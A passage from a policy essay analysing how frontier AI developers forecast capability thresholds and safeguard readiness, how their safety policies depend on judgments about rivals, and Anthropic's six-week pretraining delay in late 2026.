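| OpenAI, hacking | December 2025: plans as though each new model could reach High | February 2026: treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 2 months |
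| Anthropic, weapons | February 2025: "substantial probability" that the next model needs ASL-3 | May 2025: applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Spring 2025: possible "in the next few months" | November 2025: Gemini 3 Pro still below the threshold | At least 6 months |

These warnings were quite good, and Google's is the only one that may have been a false alarm. But none gave a date, so nobody can calculate a forecast error in months. They also covered only the next model or two. A company that has an early version of a model, or has tested its predecessor, should be able to tell that the model might cross a threshold. The developer in the example needed a forecast for a year ahead, and this record doesn't show whether developers can make one.

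The outcomes are also more decisions than measurements, because each company decided when its own forecast had come true. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, because they couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Erring in that direction is safe, but the true crossing may have come later.

Companies can also change what they are forecasting. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that protection against these insiders wasn't required because the dangers ASL-3 addresses mainly involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That may be right, but the safeguards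 it had to finish were now easier than the ones it had been planning for in February, so meeting the deadline is weaker evidence of how well it had forecast its own work.

### A threshold that is hard to recognize

The most important threshold in late 2026 is probably the one for AI that automates AI research. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as soon as summer 2027.

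Anthropic will consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. For the acceleration test, progress must be twice as fast as both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by nine, a year at double speed fits in two years of progress and multiplies them by 9 × 9 = 81. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued.

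METR and Anthropic both estimated Anthropic's recent acceleration at close to twofold, though METR's range was wide. These estimates suggest that a company can be very near a threshold and unable to tell whether it has crossed it, although they don't measure exactly what the threshold does. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by November.

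Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July version makes clear that if AI progress is constant or slowing, the threshold hasn't been crossed, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. A forecast made in March would therefore be about a slightly different event from the one judged in August. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

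### Are safeguards late?

Anthropic now publishes forecasts for some of its safeguards, with target dates, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a way to find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on October 6, 2026.

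Anthropic finished the work 2.9 months early, in 72% of the time allowed, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. But this is only one goal, and Anthropic judged the result itself. The archive also lists goals only once Anthropic has completed or substantially changed them, so goals met early appear before missed goals can. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as ambitious but achievable, and a company that expects outsiders to grade it may allow extra time when setting targets.

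The policy requires Anthropic to report any roadmap goals it misses, and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. After a few years, these reports could become the best available record of how well a developer forecasts its own safeguards. The record would be more useful if Anthropic also published a date for its next threshold with each set of goals, since the uncovered time depends on both.

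### What European rules ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires each company that signs to divide the most serious risks into tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

A company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and how uncertain it is. It may also consider combined forecasts, surveys and other estimates it has produced with other providers, but it doesn't have to.

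The code doesn't ask a company when its rivals will reach the same tier. Each company also defines its own tiers, so two developers' dates may not be comparable. Companies must publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where that helps manage the risks, so outsiders may never see the estimates. The European Commission's AI Office could still compare the estimates with what happened, and would then have a record of developers' threshold forecasts that nobody has today.

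Pooling forecasts could help a developer that has misread its own progress, because rivals using similar methods may have noticed an acceleration first. It would help less if every developer extrapolated the same public trend, since they would all make the same mistake.

### When duties depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But in a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

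Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave rivals a much larger role in it. Version 3.4, still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), has two clauses in which Anthropic promises to delay development or release if necessary. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- **The lead clause:** Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
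- **The matching clause:** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then do at least as much to reduce risk as those competitors do, and delay until it can.

If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

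Other developers have written looser or narrower clauses. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it could lower its safeguards if it could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would also have to judge that lowering them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that following its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted "similar protocols".

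Meta took rivals into account less directly in its February 2025 framework. It asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta's model might not meet that test if a competitor's model already made the catastrophe possible.

| Developer | What it must believe about rivals | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lead clause | None will soon have an equally dangerous model | It must delay if it can't show that the risk is contained |
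| Anthropic, matching clause | All those with such models have strong safeguards | It must match them, and delay if necessary |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | One has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, within limits |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Others haven't adopted similar protocols | It may not follow its own |
| Meta (February 2025) | Their models already enable the same harm | Its own model may fall below the threshold |

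Anthropic's lead clause requires the company to forecast what competitors will "soon" develop. OpenAI's clause depends on something that has already happened, which is easier to check. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead" in months, so two honest employees with the same forecasts could disagree about whether its clause applies.

### Mistakes about ability and mistakes about care

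A developer can misjudge how capable its rivals are or how careful they are, and these mistakes affect the clauses differently.

| The developer thinks its rivals are | Anthropic's lead clause | Anthropic's matching clause | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable than they are | It may delay without a real lead | It may leave out a rival that should count | It keeps safeguards that it could have lowered |
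| More capable than they are | It may not delay despite a real lead | It may count a careless rival that is really far behind | It may wrongly see a reason to lower its safeguards |
| Less careful than they are | No direct effect | It has no duty to match them | It may lower its safeguards too far |
| More careful than they are | No direct effect | It may hold itself to a higher standard than necessary | It keeps safeguards that it could have lowered |

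If Anthropic believes it is six months ahead when it has no lead, it may delay for safety's sake and fall behind a less careful rival. If it believes it has no lead when it is six months ahead, it can carry on without the strong argument about risk that the lead clause would have required. Underrating rivals, the mistake that the psychological studies suggest, therefore makes the clause stricter, while overrating them makes it weaker.

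Overrating a rival's ability can also weaken the matching clause. The clause applies only if every competitor near the threshold has strong safeguards, so one competitor without them is enough for the clause not to apply. If Anthropic wrongly believes that such a competitor is about to cross the threshold, neither clause requires a delay. Even without mistakes, the condition is hard to meet. If three competitors each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, all three would have them only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

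A developer that overrates its own safety work and thinks its rivals are careless has less reason to improve, and may use the comparison as an excuse to relax. Nobody has measured whether developers underrate each other's safety work, but they see even less of it than of each other's models. Rivals can test a model's abilities once it is released, while the security around it remains mostly hidden.

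The lead clause applies only if Anthropic has *clear* evidence of a lead, so it doesn't apply when Anthropic is unsure. Clear evidence is hard to get because any rival could have a strong model that it hasn't released. If Anthropic thought it 70% likely that no rival was close, it might reasonably conclude that this wasn't clear evidence. If the clause instead required delay unless there was clear evidence of a close competitor, the same uncertainty would require Anthropic to delay.

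Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and says it will often have to use its best judgment. That judgment could be awkward, because the clause gives a company that doesn't want to delay a reason to conclude that its rivals are close, while investors like to hear that they are far behind. A company that claimed a long technical lead while telling regulators it had no significant lead would have to explain the inconsistency.

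### Why have such clauses?

Anthropic argues that it can't control the total risk by itself. If one developer stopped to build safeguards and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, identifies this argument as the company's main justification for the rewrite.

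The argument is strongest for misuse. If terrorists can already get dangerous help from one company's model, they may gain little from another that is equally capable and unguarded. The argument is weaker for accidents. If each careless developer has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the risk with two of them is almost 10%. The second developer's precautions therefore matter almost as much when the first is careless as when it is careful.

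Anthropic's policy limits how easily it can use the argument. If the company goes ahead partly because other companies' AI is already dangerous, it has to say so in a published risk report and compare its current and future models with those of its competitors. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The report would record Anthropic's forecast about its rivals, although Anthropic could redact the details from the public version.

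Critics mostly regretted the loss of a clearer promise. PC Gamer quoted Anthropic's original position that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that pauses would no longer apply if Anthropic believed it wasn't ahead. That oversimplifies the current version, whose matching clause can require a delay from a company that isn't ahead. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, though that is a much weaker commitment than promising to pause.

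More seriously, the clauses may fail when they matter most. In the race models, developers cut the most corners when the race is close. But if two developers are level, neither has a lead, and the matching clause doesn't bind them either unless both have strong safeguards. Each can point to the other as its reason for continuing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation in similar terms.

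Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the assumption that a careful company needs to be near the front. Dario Amodei argues that good practices spread because other companies copy them to attract staff and customers, and that a leading company has the most influence. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company can spread good practices from behind, though less effectively. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the race. If Mowshowitz is right, a company loses less by falling behind than the competitor clauses imply.

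### Anthropic delays a model by six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time, and wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

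Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision, whereas Sam Altman said a security breach had forced an OpenAI pause earlier in the year.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic was prepared to give up almost half of the largest usual gap between American companies, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. If its actual lead over OpenAI was only one month, the delay could put it behind.

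Given these beliefs about rivals, the lead clause probably did not require the delay. A company that thinks its competitors are a few months behind can hardly claim clear evidence that none of them will soon have a similar model. Anthropic seems to have delayed by choice, which its policy allows.

The six-week delay may slow AI progress by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect.

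The main reason is that the delay affects one training run while research continues. Staff can still run smaller experiments and improve their methods, so later models can make up most of the lost time. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research. If that wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would have a larger effect than delaying one run. Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, because the waits add up.

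Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since one was talking about the next model and the other about dangerous abilities in general. The number that matters depends on which model crosses the threshold. In the example at the start of this section, the developer had two uncovered months. If the delayed model would cross the threshold, six more weeks of preparation would leave about 18 days uncovered. If a later model would cross it, the delay would cover two or three more days.

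Lifland's estimate also affects what we can infer from the delay about Anthropic's beliefs. A delay that barely sets a company back is weak evidence that the company is worried. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. The same commenter thought OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount because of safety problems, in which case Anthropic may have lost little ground.

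Six weeks is also short compared with what safety researchers want. In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. If so, a commitment to delay only while leading could never give a developer enough time, even if it judged its lead perfectly.

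Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's lead over China should be measured in computing power rather than months. The US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and this advantage becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. By that measure, officials who see a lead of only six to 12 months may be overrating China and rejecting a slowdown that America could make without losing its lead. But the advantage belongs to the country as a whole, so it doesn't help Anthropic decide whether to wait for OpenAI.

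### Whose forecasts should count?

One remedy is to get forecasts from people outside the company. They have less reason to please investors, and they didn't make the plans they are judging. But outsiders have tended to underestimate AI progress, including in hacking. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a capability threshold, because a developer that trusted them would start its safeguards too late.

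Outsiders may be more useful for forecasting when the safeguards will be ready. Observers in the planning fallacy experiments predicted later dates than the people doing the work, and it is safer to predict safeguards too late than too early. A cautious developer could therefore plan around the earliest credible date for the threshold and the latest credible date for the safeguards.

Suppose a developer's own staff expect to cross the threshold in 9 months and finish the safeguards in 6, while outsiders expect 14 and 10. The staff expect to have three months to spare, and the outsiders expect four. But if the threshold is crossed in 9 months, as the staff expect, and the safeguards take 10, as the outsiders expect, the safeguards would be a month late. This combination tests whether the plan would survive if each group were right about what it tends to judge more cautiously. The developer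 should record it separately from its best estimate.

Outsiders would know more if they had access to the companies' internal work. Amodei has called for evaluators to work inside companies with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants the law to require testing by government agencies or organizations they license.

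If the same organization had evaluators at several companies, it could make Anthropic's lead clause much easier to apply. Anthropic could ask whether any competitor was likely to cross the threshold within, say, six months, and the organization could answer yes or no without revealing anything else. But even that answer would be commercially sensitive, and in the race models, learning that a rival is close can make a developer less careful. The organization could instead give the answer only to the board or a regulator.

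Shared tests would help developers and regulators agree about who is ahead. They would have to choose the tests before seeing the results, because the choice can change who appears to be ahead. After the Mythos announcement, Anthropic could have concluded that it had no lead over OpenAI or a significant one, depending on which hacking tests it relied on. Public tests also miss unreleased models, so a commitment that depends on a developer's lead would need companies to run the same tests on their internal models and let someone check the scores.

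### Acting on what models can already do

A developer could avoid forecasting dates by starting work on safeguards when a model reaches a measured level of ability. That level has to be low enough to leave time for the work, so the right level still depends on how fast AI is improving.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours (an invented threshold) and the safeguards take nine months to put in place. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow 5.7-fold during that work, so the developer should start when they reach about 18 hours. If the doubling time then fell to 1.8 months, the developer should have started at about three hours. Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. At the current pace they would reach 100 hours about seven months later, so a developer that started work on the safeguards in November would finish two months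 late.

Anthropic's first policy used a fixed safety buffer for this purpose. It aimed to test models early enough that effective computing power could increase sixfold before they became dangerous. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That is a fair criticism of any particular number, but a developer still has to start the work at some point, even without knowing the right buffer size.

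People can also disagree about whether a model has reached a measured trigger, as the range of estimates for Anthropic's acceleration shows. Amodei wants governments to block the training or release of models that cross certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The AI Futures Project supports giving governments that power, but expects disputed judgment calls. It would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because officials could enforce that without deciding how dangerous a model is or who is ahead.

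Waiting periods also rely less on forecasts. Amodei suggests that the law should initially make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. In the example, that would roughly cover the two months before the safeguards were ready, but it would address only the dangers of automated research. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement.

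Unlike thresholds, caps and waiting periods slow down safe models as well as dangerous ones. They also need to bind every serious competitor, or a developer that obeys them will still worry about rivals that don't. After earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. If each developer could verify that its rivals were waiting too, its decision to wait would depend much less on how far ahead it thought it was.
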